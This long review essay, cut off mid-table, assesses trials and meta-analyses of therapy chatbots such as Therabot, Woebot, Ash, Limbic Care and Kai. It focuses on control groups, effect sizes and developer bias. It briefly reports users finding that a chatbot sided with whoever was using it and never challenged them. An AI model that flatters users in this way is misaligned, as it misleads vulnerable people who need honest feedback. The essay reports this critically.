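Talking to a chatbot may be easier than talking to a therapist partly because it removes a risk that therapy needs, that of being judged by another person. Suppose a man believes that anyone who knew about his panic attacks would despise him. If he tells a therapist, who listens and is plainly not disgusted, he learns that his belief was wrong. If he tells a chatbot, he learns much less, because he never thought that software would despise him. Stamatis and colleagues note that many theories of therapy hold that getting through this kind of discomfort with a good therapist is part of what helps.

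*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* reports an experiment in which people felt closer to a partner whose replies an AI had written than to a human partner. This advantage appeared only when they believed that a human had written the AI's replies.

A chatbot's acceptance can also be too uncritical. Carl Rogers thought that a counsellor should accept a client without conditions, and *A Conditional Companion* suggests that language models appear to offer this. But accepting a person is different from agreeing with everything they say. One Ash user and her husband consulted it about the same issue, and she concluded that it always sided with whoever was using it. Of the 42 users who criticised Ash in the survey, 17 missed a human presence and eight said it did not challenge them.

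People who tell a chatbot more do not necessarily feel better. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who used chatbots mainly for companionship tended to have lower well-being, and that the link was stronger among those who disclosed more. This pattern appeared in only one of the paper's measures of companionship use, and unhappy people may have more to disclose.

These objections matter less for a person who would otherwise tell nobody. The man with panic attacks may be unable to tell a therapist about them, and telling a chatbot first could be a manageable step, much as exposure treatment starts with the least frightening situation. Stamatis and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could make users more comfortable with disclosure and eventually propose moving to human care. But exposure treatment works by going on to harder steps, and a chatbot that is always available and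 never disapproves gives the user little reason to do that.

How much is lost by using a chatbot instead of a human counsellor also depends on the problem. Someone who wants help with sleep can follow a programme of regular bedtimes without confiding in anybody. For someone whose main problem is shame or fear of other people, being known by another person and not rejected may be a large part of the treatment.

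## Trials of whether chatbots reduce symptoms

Only a few randomised trials have tested whether generative chatbots reduce symptoms, and the results depend heavily on what the comparison group received.

### An early trial of Woebot

Research on generative chatbots grew out of work on rule-based ones. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, recruited 70 people aged 18 to 28 from an American university community. All reported symptoms of depression or anxiety. A computer assigned 34 to the chatbot Woebot for two weeks, and the other 36 received a link to a government e-book about depression in college students.

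Woebot began each conversation by asking what was going on and how the student felt. It then taught an idea from CBT through a short video or a word game. It sent a message every day or two to start the next conversation, and students talked to it about 12 times on average.

At the end of the trial, the Woebot group averaged 11.14 on the PHQ-9 and the e-book group 13.67, adjusted for starting scores (d = 0.44). Woebot made no significant difference to anxiety, which fell in both groups among students who finished the trial.

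The comparison was uneven because Woebot kept contacting its users, while the students with the e-book may never have opened it. In the e-book group, 31% dropped out, compared with 9% in the Woebot group, so the researchers had to estimate many of the missing scores. Darcy, the second author, founded the company that made Woebot. Later trials of generative chatbots share several of these weaknesses.

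### Therabot and the 51% figure

Heinz and colleagues published the first randomised trial of a generative therapy chatbot in March 2025. They recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these. For four weeks, 106 participants used Therabot with daily prompts, and they could keep using it for another four weeks without prompts. The other 104 were on a waiting list. Only seven people dropped out.

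Dartmouth announced average falls of 51% in symptoms of depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. Each percentage compares the Therabot group's scores at the end with the same group's scores at the start. None of them measures the effect of the chatbot, because people on the waiting list improved too. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a blog review of the trial, gives the average changes on the PHQ-9:

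| | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | 3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | 3.71 |

The 51% fall that Dartmouth announced appears to be the one at week eight. A fall of 7.93 points is 51% of about 15.5, so the chatbot group's starting score was roughly 15.5. If the waiting-list group started at the same level, its scores fell by about 27%. The chatbot accounted for the remaining 3.7 points, or 24% of the starting score, less than half of the announced fall.

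That is still a substantial benefit. Doctors often treat a five-point fall on the PHQ-9 as a meaningful improvement. If the changes followed a normal distribution, about 57% of Therabot users and 35% of people on the waiting list improved by that much in four weeks, so for every 100 people who used Therabot, about 22 more improved meaningfully than would have without it.

Dividing the 3.5-point difference by the standard deviation of the changes, about 6.1, gives an effect size of 0.58. The Mental Elf reports larger effects for the other conditions, though the trial's analysis may have used a different standard deviation. For anxiety, d was 0.84 after four weeks and 0.79 after eight, and for weight concerns it was 0.82 and 0.63. These estimates are imprecise because each condition had few participants. The effect on weight concerns at eight weeks could be anywhere from 0.07 to 1.18.

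Participants also rated their therapeutic alliance with Therabot, meaning the bond they felt and how much they agreed with it on goals and tasks. The average was 3.59 on a scale from 1 to 5, which Heinz and colleagues describe as similar to what patients report in ordinary outpatient therapy. The trial cannot show that the bond caused the improvement.

The trial's main weakness is that it compared the chatbot with a waiting list. Participants knew whether they had the chatbot, and all the main results come from questionnaires they filled in themselves. People who have spent six hours with a new app may be more inclined to report feeling better than people who are still waiting. Staff also monitored every message, so the trial tested a chatbot under close human supervision. Jacobson compared the results with those of the best cognitive therapy, but no participant was assigned to a therapist.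 Heinz and colleagues call for a trial with an active control group.

The sample was also unusual. About 60% had at least a bachelor's degree, and people who answer an advertisement for an AI therapy trial are probably more open to AI than most. Random assignment keeps the comparison between the two groups fair, but the benefit may be smaller among people who distrust AI.

### Improvement without a comparison group

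Hull and colleagues' pilot study of Ash had no comparison group. It followed 305 users who scored 10 or higher on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 at the start. Ten weeks later, their depression scores had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and their anxiety scores by 0.79.

These figures can't be compared directly with the smaller 0.58 for Therabot, because they compare users with their own earlier scores and so include any improvement that would have happened without Ash. In the Therabot trial, the same calculation gives a fairly large improvement, 4.22 / 5.94 = 0.71, for people on the waiting list, who used no chatbot.

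Part of the reason is regression to the mean. Suppose a woman's PHQ-9 score drifts between 7 and 13. If a study requires a score of at least 10, she can join only during a bad spell, and her next score will probably be lower whatever she does. Every study that selects people for high scores has this problem.

Hull and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out natural recovery or a placebo effect. They argue that the improvement was larger than published estimates for either, including a placebo effect of about 0.28 for digital treatments. But those estimates come from other studies, whose participants differed from the Ash users in ways that nobody measured.

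The researchers also included only users who had completed at least one follow-up questionnaire, so anyone who tried Ash once, found it useless and never came back is missing from the results. Even among these users, the researchers classed 48.2% as non-responders, while 42.3% improved steadily and 9.5% improved quickly.

Users who spent more days and minutes with Ash improved more, but only in the two groups that were improving. Heavy use may have helped them, or they may have kept using the app because they felt better. Similarly, users who reported a stronger alliance after two weeks had better results later, but some of them may already have begun to recover.

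Participants in the pilot used Ash for an average of nine hours over six weeks, and 43% had at least one conversation with it in weeks seven to ten. This is good evidence that Ash gets some people to talk, but it only weakly suggests that they get better as a result.

### More use, the same symptoms

McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, compared Limbic Care, an app built around a generative chatbot, with a digital workbook, and measured use and symptoms separately. The 540 participants were American adults with raised scores for anxiety or depression who were not in therapy. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies.

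A computer assigned 322 people to the app and 218 to the workbook for six weeks. Both groups could choose a course on worry, low mood or sleep, and the app and workbook taught the same CBT lessons in the same order. The workbook presented the lessons as text, pictures and blank boxes. The app led users through the exercises in conversation, and also offered open-ended chat and guided sessions that explored a problem before suggesting an exercise. The researchers paid participants for answering weekly surveys but not for using the materials.

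| Average over six weeks | Limbic Care | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Fall in PHQ-9 score | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| Fall in GAD-7 score | 2.46 | 3.13 |

People spent almost four times as long with the app but improved no more. The trial was large enough for its statistical model to put the difference between the groups over six weeks at less than one point in either direction on both questionnaires, with 95% confidence. A large advantage for the chatbot is therefore unlikely, at least when people use it as little as they did here.

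An hour of use over six weeks is low compared with Therabot's users, who averaged about six hours. Therabot sent daily prompts encouraging people to return, whereas McFadyen and colleagues deliberately sent no reminders apart from the weekly surveys. By the sixth week, people were opening Limbic Care about once a week and the workbook hardly at all. Limbic Care might have outperformed the workbook if people had used it more, but we can't tell from this trial.

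The trial had no waiting-list group, so it is also unclear whether either product worked. McFadyen and colleagues think both did, partly because the improvements were larger than those typical of waiting lists. Yet people on Therabot's waiting list improved by 2.63 points on the PHQ-9 in four weeks, almost exactly as much as each group in this trial. Therabot's participants had more severe depression and so more room to improve, but the similarity is a reason to be cautious about attributing the workbook group's improvement to 16 minutes with a workbook. That group's anxiety fell by 0.76 standard deviations, close to the figure for Ash.

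The researchers then looked for users who had benefited more. Anxiety fell faster among people who completed more guided sessions, and those who chose these sessions also reported greater gains in everyday functioning than people who had read a reasonable amount of the workbook. Structured conversation may help more than free chat, but participants chose the sessions themselves, and those who did may have been more motivated from the start. The researchers tested several features without correcting for the number of tests, and they present the result as a hypothesis for another trial.

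### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

If an ordinary chatbot helps as much as one designed for therapy, the therapeutic design may add little. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly in English-speaking adults who were not receiving psychiatric treatment. The study enrolled 185 people and analysed the 147 who completed the first questionnaire.

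One group of 44 used ChatMind, an app that follows solution-focused therapy, in which the therapist spends little time on the causes of a problem and helps the client find a small next step. A second group of 60 used ChatGPT, then running mainly on GPT-4o, and talked to it as they would to a therapy chatbot. Both groups were supposed to have three conversations a week for three weeks. The remaining 43 people only filled in questionnaires.

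PHQ-9 scores improved by 2.67 points more with ChatMind (d = 0.47) and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT (d = 0.44) than with questionnaires alone. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or scores on a second questionnaire about how badly depression disrupts daily life. Both PHQ-9 improvements were smaller than the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues cite as the smallest difference that matters to patients.

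The difference between the two chatbots was only 0.19 points (d = 0.03), but the groups were small, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2.59 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.20 points in ChatGPT's. The trial therefore does not show that the two are equally good. If a larger trial found a similarly small difference, developers would have trouble justifying the cost of a purpose-built chatbot by its effect on symptoms alone. They would need to show that it was safer or worked better for people with particular needs.

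Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. Kuta and colleagues suggest that ChatMind's fixed format and the promotional code needed to open it may have discouraged people. Only 92 of the 147 participants filled in the final questionnaire. The statistical model includes everyone, but it assumes that those who did not reply resembled those who did, apart from differences recorded in the data it uses. If people who felt worse were less likely to reply, both chatbots would look more effective than they were.

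### Pooled results

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials into an average, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. *Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 32 trials of conversational programs, including animated characters and virtual-reality therapists as well as chatbots. These trials predate ChatGPT. More recent reviews are narrower. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) included 29 trials of chatbots that deliver CBT to adults with symptoms. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used stricter criteria and included only ten. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots)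 for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covered university students.

The table gives their effect sizes, with positive numbers favouring the chatbot. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant, and a dash means the review did not pool later results.

| Review | Depression, at the end | Depression, later | Anxiety, at the end | Anxiety, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
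| He and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.08* |
| Gong and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.19* |
| Shao and colleagues | 0.41 | – | 0.44 | – |
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.40 | – | 0.03* | – |

An effect of 0.3 is modest. A randomly chosen chatbot user would have milder symptoms than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect and 65% for the largest effect in the table, 0.55.

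The benefit also shrinks after treatment ends. In both reviews that pooled follow-up results, the effect on depression fell by about 40% or more, and the effect on anxiety was no longer significant. People may stop practising what they learned, or the comparison group may catch up as its members recover. The difference between groups in the Therabot trial did not shrink between weeks four and eight, but participants still had the chatbot during that time.

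The findings on anxiety are inconsistent. Yuan and colleagues found almost no effect, and eight of their ten trials used chatbots that pick prepared replies. Shao and colleagues pooled four student trials for anxiety. Two of the chatbots had generative features, and one of these was tested in a trial of 995 students that also had a group-therapy arm. Generative chatbots may reduce anxiety more than those that pick prepared replies, which would fit Therabot's result, but Kuta and colleagues and McFadyen and colleagues found no such advantage. The trials also differ in their participants, length and comparison groups, so the kind of chatbot may not explain the inconsistent findings.

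Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, analysed only generative chatbots and hybrids of generative and scripted ones. Across 14 trials with 6,314 participants, the average effect was 0.30, and the 95% confidence interval for that average ran from 0.004 to 0.59. The prediction interval, which estimates where the effect in a new setting would probably fall, ran from −0.85 to 1.67, so the average gives little idea of what any particular chatbot will do.

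This spread is unsurprising because the pooled trials had very different purposes. One tested a chatbot for Chinese students who felt anxious about speaking English, and another gave patients answers from ChatGPT before knee surgery. Neither is much like counselling. Zhang and colleagues also found that chatbots offering company or emotional support did better than those that helped with specific tasks, but 14 trials this varied are too few to establish why.

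*Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (2026) combined 11 trials and found an average effect of 0.46 on depression, with a confidence interval that included no effect. Differences between the trials, rather than chance, accounted for 87% of the variation in results. Removing the small 2017 Woebot trial lowered that share to 60%. Yuan and colleagues also included this trial among the ten they pooled, so the two meta-analyses do not independently confirm each other, even where their averages agree.

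It is harder to say whether better trials find smaller effects. When He and colleagues repeated their analysis using only trials with a low risk of bias, the effect on depression rose slightly, from 0.29 to 0.32. Correcting for the possibility that disappointing results went unpublished lowered it to 0.26. But even a well-run trial can rarely hide from participants whether they are using a chatbot, and neither adjustment can remove the effect of that knowledge on their answers. Gong and colleagues rated the certainty of their evidence as low or very low, mainly because many trials had a high risk of bias and their results varied widely.

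### How the comparison group changes the result

A chatbot's effect on depression depends heavily on what it is compared with. The table shows results from four trials as the difference in PHQ-9 improvement or, for Woebot, in adjusted final scores.

| Chatbot | Comparison group | Advantage on the PHQ-9 | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | 3.5 points | 0.58 |
| ChatMind | Questionnaires only | 2.7 points | 0.47 |
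| Woebot | E-book about depression | 2.5 points | 0.44 |
| ChatMind | ChatGPT | 0.2 points | 0.03 |
| Limbic Care | CBT workbook | About 0 | About 0 |

These trials also differ in length and in how ill their participants were, so the comparison group cannot explain every difference in their results. The effect of the comparison group is clearest in the ChatMind trial, where the same users over three weeks appeared to do moderately well compared with no intervention but no better than average compared with ChatGPT.

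Comparing a treatment with a waiting list can make the treatment look better. People who get the treatment also get attention, something new to try and a reason to hope, all of which may lift their mood whatever the chatbot writes. People on the list may be disappointed, and may put off looking for other help because they expect to get the chatbot soon. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, scores in the questionnaire-only group rose by 0.64 points. That rise could easily be due to chance, but it makes up about a quarter of ChatMind's advantage.

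An active control group deals with much of this problem because every participant gets something. Shao and colleagues analysed such trials separately and could pool only two, both comparing a problem-solving chatbot called MYLO with a version of ELIZA. The students who used ELIZA did slightly better on depression and anxiety, but the differences were well within the range of chance. Both programs are rule-based, so the result is of little use for judging generative chatbots. It does show how hard it can be for a new program to beat a simple one that asks open questions.

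Researchers compare treatments with a waiting list partly because such trials need fewer people and so cost less. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a trial needs roughly 16 / d² people in each group, where d is the standardized effect size. Detecting an effect of 0.6 against a waiting list takes about 44 people per group. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between two treatments takes about 400, and dropouts raise the number needed. The trial by Kuta and colleagues had enough people to detect a medium-to-large effect against no treatment, but it was far too small to distinguish between two chatbots that both help a little.

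A trial with only an active control, such as Limbic Care's, has the opposite weakness, because two useless treatments will also produce equal results. The most informative design compares three groups: chatbot, another treatment and waiting list. Kuta and colleagues used this design in a small trial.

### Trials run by developers

The chatbots' developers were involved in most of these trials. The Dartmouth team that built Therabot also tested it. Employees of Limbic tested Limbic Care, two of the four researchers in the Ash pilot work for its maker, and Darcy co-wrote the Woebot study. Kuta and colleagues are based at universities, but they recruited some participants through another app made by ChatMind's parent company.

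Developers know their product best, and few other people would pay for a trial of it. But they also have a stake in the result and make many decisions that can influence it. Limbic's staff, for example, wrote the workbook that the company compared with its app. They based it on NHS materials and had certified CBT therapists develop it, but they admit that producing it in-house could have introduced bias.

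McFadyen and colleagues also changed their plans. They registered the trial to test whether the app was no worse than the workbook, but then analysed whether it was better. They also replaced one main outcome, how much of the therapy people completed, with the time people spent on it, because their software could not track which pages of the workbook people had read. The new measure favoured the app, as a conversation takes longer than reading a page. Readers can spot these changes only because the researchers publicly registered their original plan and explained how they had departed from it.

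To their credit, Limbic's researchers published a result that was disappointing for their company, but they still emphasised the good news. Their paper's title is about engagement, and they conclude that clinical AI is an effective solution for increasing it. Dartmouth similarly led its announcement with the 51% fall, although Heinz and Jacobson both warned in the same announcement that chatbots need human oversight.

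An independent team could test the same product against a comparison group it chose itself. This would be more convincing than another trial by the developer, particularly if the team also fixed the main outcome and the analysis before seeing any results. The team would have to work quickly, since the ChatGPT that Kuta and colleagues tested in late 2024 and early 2025 is already several generations old.

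### People the trials leave out

Most researchers exclude people in serious danger from chatbot trials. McFadyen and colleagues excluded anyone who reported being at risk of harming themselves or others, as well as heavy drinkers and frequent drug users. Hull and colleagues excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, psychosis or severe addiction. These exclusions protect participants, since it would be hard to justify giving an untested chatbot to someone who might die if it failed.

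The results apply mainly to people with milder problems. Participants in the Limbic Care trial started with average scores of about 10 on the PHQ-9, near the usual cutoff, compared with about 15.5 for people with depression in the Therabot trial. These studies don't show how a chatbot would affect someone who is actively suicidal. Such a person might benefit more than average because they have more room to improve, or might get worse while relying on a program that cannot intervene. McFadyen and colleagues report no serious adverse events, but that is reassuring only for the kind of people they admitted.

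General-purpose chatbots do not screen users for suicidal thoughts or psychosis before a conversation, so some people whom researchers would exclude from trials are already using them. The trial averages do not include their results.

The trials may also miss many of the people who stay out of therapy because of cost, lack of time or shame. In the Limbic Care trial, 53% of participants had been in therapy before. Women made up 82% of the Ash pilot and 73% of the trial by Kuta and colleagues, although men are among the groups that stigma deters most. In the Kuta trial, older people and those with less positive attitudes to AI were less likely to complete the final questionnaire. A chatbot that reduces symptoms among willing volunteers may do less for people who have to be persuaded to try it.

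## How chatbots compare with human therapists

Most trials have compared chatbots with a waiting list, a workbook or another chatbot, so they are little help to someone who could see a therapist. A large trial in Israel compared a chatbot with group therapy. Other studies had clinicians rate chatbot sessions as they would a therapist's, or asked users how strong a bond they felt with the program.

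### The Kai trial

Kai is a purpose-built chatbot that people use through WhatsApp or iMessage. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues tested it on 995 Israeli university students who reported psychological distress. They randomly assigned 336 to Kai for 12 weeks, 331 to face-to-face group therapy and 328 to a waiting list.

Kai sent prompts in the morning, guided reflection in the evening and reminders in between, and students could write to it at any time. Its exercises came from CBT, mindfulness and several other methods. Students in group therapy covered similar material in 12 weekly 90-minute sessions, in groups of about 20 led by a licensed clinical psychologist.

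At the end of the 12 weeks, Kai had reduced anxiety on the GAD-7 by 2.17 points more than group therapy and 2.15 points more than the waiting list. It had reduced depression on the PHQ-9 by 1.99 points more than the waiting list, but its advantage over group therapy on depression was not significant after adjustment. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) did not differ between the groups.

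*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, gives most of the detail. It reports 977 randomised students, 18 fewer than the main paper, without explaining the difference. The results barely change, with Kai's advantage over the waiting list on anxiety at 2.08 points in the smaller sample. Both papers report the same trial, so anyone pooling trials should count it once.

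Anat Shoshani, the first author, is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, which makes the chatbot (Dolan, 2026, *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*). As precautions, a research assistant with no ties to the company ran the randomisation, and the analysts did not know which group was which. The companion paper describes the trial as pre-registered, but the researchers registered it on 12 May 2025, a month after they began collecting data. This is a minor fault, because no student could have finished the 12 weeks by then.

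### Where the anxiety gap came from

The average GAD-7 scores in the companion paper show how the gap arose:

| Group | Start | After 12 weeks | Change | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | −0.91 | 6.18 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | +1.18 | 8.53 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | +1.16 | 8.78 |

Students who used Kai were slightly less anxious after three months, improving by 0.91 points on a scale that runs to 21. The waiting-list group got worse by 1.16 points, which accounts for 56% of the 2.07-point gap between the groups.

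The waiting list suggests that Kai's users would have got worse without it, and preventing that is still a real benefit. In *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Shoshani told HCPLive that the trial took place during a prolonged period of stress in Israel. If events were making all the students more anxious, Kai may have prevented some of that increase in its users. It is unclear whether it would have the same effect in calmer times.

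Some of the rise on the waiting list could also be due to disappointment at not getting help. That can't be the whole explanation, because the students in group therapy got worse by almost exactly the same amount during treatment, even though they attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 sessions.

Group therapy therefore did no better than no treatment at reducing anxiety, so Kai's better result is little evidence of how it would compare with a treatment that works. Group therapy did work better than the waiting list on depression, by 1.25 points, and on that measure Kai's lead over it was only 0.65 points.

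Kai looks far better when the results are presented as the share of students who fell below a cutoff. Of the students who started at 10 or higher on the GAD-7, 56.5% of Kai's users were below 10 after 12 weeks, compared with 10.4% in group therapy and 7.3% on the waiting list. HCPLive reports the main paper's figures as 57.9%, 14.4% and 9.8%. On this measure, a student who went from 10 to 9 counts the same as one who went from 18 to 3. The waiting-list figure is also remarkably low, since regression to the mean normally takes some untreated people below a cutoff. By comparison, 54.3% of waiting-list students who started above the PTSD cutoff fell below it.

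At the three-month follow-up, the difference between the groups on this measure was still significant for anxiety but not for depression. Only 64.4% of the students answered the follow-up questionnaires. Response rates were almost equal in the three groups, which makes a result skewed toward one group less likely, but the students who answered may have been doing better or worse than those who didn't. The companion paper lists 12-week scores for every student, although 39% had stopped using Kai by then, and does not indicate whether any of the scores were estimates.

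The students had only mild symptoms on average, scoring 7.9 on the PHQ-9 and 7.4 on the GAD-7 at the start, below the usual cutoff of 10 on both. The researchers excluded anyone who had psychosis or acute suicidal thoughts, was already in therapy, or was taking psychiatric medication. The trial therefore shows what Kai can do for stressed students, who are numerous and often untreated, but not what it can do for patients a clinic would treat for an anxiety disorder.

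### One psychologist for twenty students

Patients in group therapy share the therapist's attention, which matters for this comparison because a patient in individual therapy has all of it. If 20 people share a 90-minute session equally, each has four and a half minutes to speak. Over the course, the psychologist spent 18 hours with each group, or less than an hour per student.

Students using the chatbot Kai spent about 82 minutes a week with it. If that average covers all 12 weeks, they spent roughly 16 hours in total, about as long as students in group therapy spent in sessions. But conversations with Kai were entirely about the student's own troubles and could happen at any time, including the night before an exam. Shoshani and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect this personal attention and constant access more than the content of the treatment. Individual therapists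 also offer personal attention, so the trial can't show that a chatbot would have the same advantage over them.

Kai also had human oversight. Software scanned the messages for signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians reviewed the conversations it flagged and could contact the student. The companion paper does not report how often they contacted students. If they rarely did, the results were almost entirely due to the chatbot, though the clinicians still made it safer to offer. The trial is therefore not evidence that the same chatbot would be safe without clinicians.

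The investigators wrote that Kai's role is "likely best suited as an adjunct or early intervention tool", according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young adults*.

### Loneliness and attachment

Shoshani and colleagues also looked for moderators, which are characteristics of a person that make a treatment work better or worse. They measured students' loneliness, how much support they felt they had from others, and their attachment style, which is how a person usually relates to people they are close to. People with anxious attachment worry about rejection and want a lot of reassurance. Those with avoidant attachment value their independence and dislike relying on others.

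The table shows how many points Kai took off anxiety for different students.

| Characteristic | Students low on it | Students high on it |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1.14 | 2.92 |
| Anxious attachment | 1.55 | 2.60 |
| Avoidant attachment | 1.99 | 2.41 |
| Support from others | 2.65 | 2.11 |

Loneliness made the largest difference. Lonely students also improved more on depression (2.11 points compared with 1.23) and on well-being. This is some of the better evidence for the proponents' case, because people who lack human company are among those chatbots are supposed to reach.

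The loneliest students also used Kai more, writing about 2,490 words a week and spending 124 minutes with it, while the least lonely wrote 1,217 words and spent 61 minutes. In the researchers' statistical model, the number of messages accounted for the whole link between these vulnerabilities and the fall in anxiety. However, they built the model after seeing the data, and they did not assign students to write more or less. Students who were already feeling better may have kept writing because the conversations had become pleasant.

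Loneliness also predicted a larger fall in anxiety among the students in group therapy, so lonely people may benefit from almost any regular contact. But lonely students gained less well-being than others from group therapy and more than others from Kai. They may find it hard to feel at ease in a room of 20 strangers.

Dolan reports that people who used Kai became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. Some may have felt well enough not to need a therapist, while others may have settled for the chatbot when a therapist would have helped them more. The trial recorded students' intentions, and it would take a longer follow-up to learn whether they sought therapy.

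### Scoring chatbots as therapists

Researchers can also compare chatbots and therapists by rating what happens in a session. The usual tool for CBT is the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. A trained rater scores 11 skills from 0 (incompetent) to 6 (excellent), for a total of up to 66, and 40 is the accepted threshold for competence. Some skills are general, such as warmth and collaboration, and others are specific to CBT, such as finding the belief behind a problem and choosing a technique to change it.

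In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues gave 65 students with mild to moderate distress one session each with a chatbot. The session lasted 30 minutes, and a second language model tracked the time and the conversation and signalled the chatbot when to move on, for example from exploring the problem to trying an exercise (Dolan, 2026, *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*). Graduate students rated the transcripts. For comparison, the researchers pooled 18 earlier studies in which raters had scored human therapists on the same scale.

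The chatbot averaged 38.1 points after adjustment and the human therapists 40.3, a small difference (d = −0.30). The chatbot reached the 40-point threshold in 30 of its 65 sessions. The human average was barely above that threshold, so many human sessions must have fallen short too. The comparison also depended on the quality of the human studies. The chatbot did about as well as therapists in the six best studies (d = −0.08) and clearly better than those in five studies of medium quality (d = 0.52). Six studies are too few to establish that the chatbot and therapists perform equally well.

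The chatbot was better than the therapists at general skills such as expressing empathy and validating feelings. It was worse at identifying key beliefs, helping students reach their own insights, and fitting its methods to the person. Suppose two students dread giving a presentation. One is sure that one stumble will make everyone think she is stupid, and the other never prepares and knows it will show. A chatbot that sympathises with both and teaches both to question their fears follows the method but helps only the first, because the second needs a plan for preparing.

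Arthur Herbener told Dolan that he was surprised by how much the chatbot's skill varied between sessions. An average does not show this variation, and there is no supervisor to notice when a user has a bad session.

Several features of the study weaken the comparison. The raters knew they were rating an AI. They also read text, but the scale was designed for recordings, in which a rater can hear a pause or a change of tone. The human scores came from other studies with other clients, some of whom were probably much harder to help. A single session can't show whether a chatbot would follow up on homework or revise a plan that wasn't working.

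Direct comparisons have given conflicting results, partly because the chatbots differed so much. Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025) describes an experiment at Emory University in which a psychiatrist and ChatGPT-3.5 each held a 45-minute text session with the same role-playing patient. Of the 75 mental-health professionals who read the transcripts without knowing that AI was involved, 43% rated the psychiatrist very skilful and 16% rated ChatGPT very skilful. ChatGPT often asked too few questions. The experiment tested only one psychiatrist, and the model was already old at the time.

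*A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) summarises a more recent experiment by Limbic, the company behind Limbic Care. The company randomly assigned 227 people to a live session with a standard language model, the same model plus Limbic's own reasoning software, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted the sessions. The version with Limbic's software scored higher than the therapists on every skill, including empathy and structure, and 43% higher on average than the standard models.

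Hiding the source of the transcripts removes the bias that Herbener and colleagues could not avoid. But the company ran the study, and the therapists worked in text, as The Hemingway Report's *AI Outperforms Human Therapists in Text-Based CBT Delivery* makes clear. A language model writes a polished paragraph in seconds, while a therapist who types is much slower than one who speaks and cannot use tone of voice or facial expressions. The result applies to text therapy and might differ for in-person sessions.

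A high score also does not guarantee that clients get better. Limbic Care did no better than a workbook in the trial by McFadyen and colleagues, although that trial may have used a different version of the software. Herbener noted of his own study that observable skill is not the same as clinical effectiveness.

Developers can now train chatbots on the scale itself. *TherapyGym* (2026) describes a chatbot trained with rewards generated by another model. An outside clinician, blind to the version, rated ten sessions from before the training and ten from after it. The average rose from 0.189 to 0.689 on a nine-skill version of the scale. If 1 is the maximum, the usual threshold for competence is equivalent to about 0.61, so the training took the chatbot from very poor to competent. The researchers also found that a chatbot could not raise its score by stuffing its replies with CBT vocabulary.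 However, the result rests on one clinician's ratings of 20 sessions, and a scale becomes less useful as an independent test when developers train on it.

Studies of single replies are even weaker evidence, because a good answer to one question requires no memory, plan or response to what the client does next. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists rated ChatGPT's written answers above other therapists' answers on all six qualities they assessed. Quartz (2026) objects that the warmth rated highly in these studies is a reflex that good clinicians learn to override, because a client sometimes needs to hear something unwelcome.

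The comparison also depends on which humans are chosen. In *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), three licensed psychologists compared 27 sessions by peer counsellors with 27 generated by a language model. The model kept more closely to CBT than the peer counsellors, who tended to drift from it. Peer counsellors are not therapists, but for many people they are a more realistic alternative to a chatbot than a therapist is.

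### What alliance scores measure

Therapeutic alliance predicts how well people do in human therapy, so developers often try to show that their chatbots achieve it too. Therabot's users gave it alliance scores similar to those outpatients give their therapists, and Dolan reports that Kai's users rated it as warm and professional as the psychologists who led the groups.

The standard questionnaire, the Working Alliance Inventory, has 12 statements that people rate from 1 to 5. Four concern the bond, four the goals and four the tasks of therapy. To use it on a chatbot, researchers replace the word "therapist" with the program's name. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, 2021) reports results from 36,070 Woebot users who completed this version within five days of first using the program.

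| Statement (some reworded) | Average rating |
|---|---|
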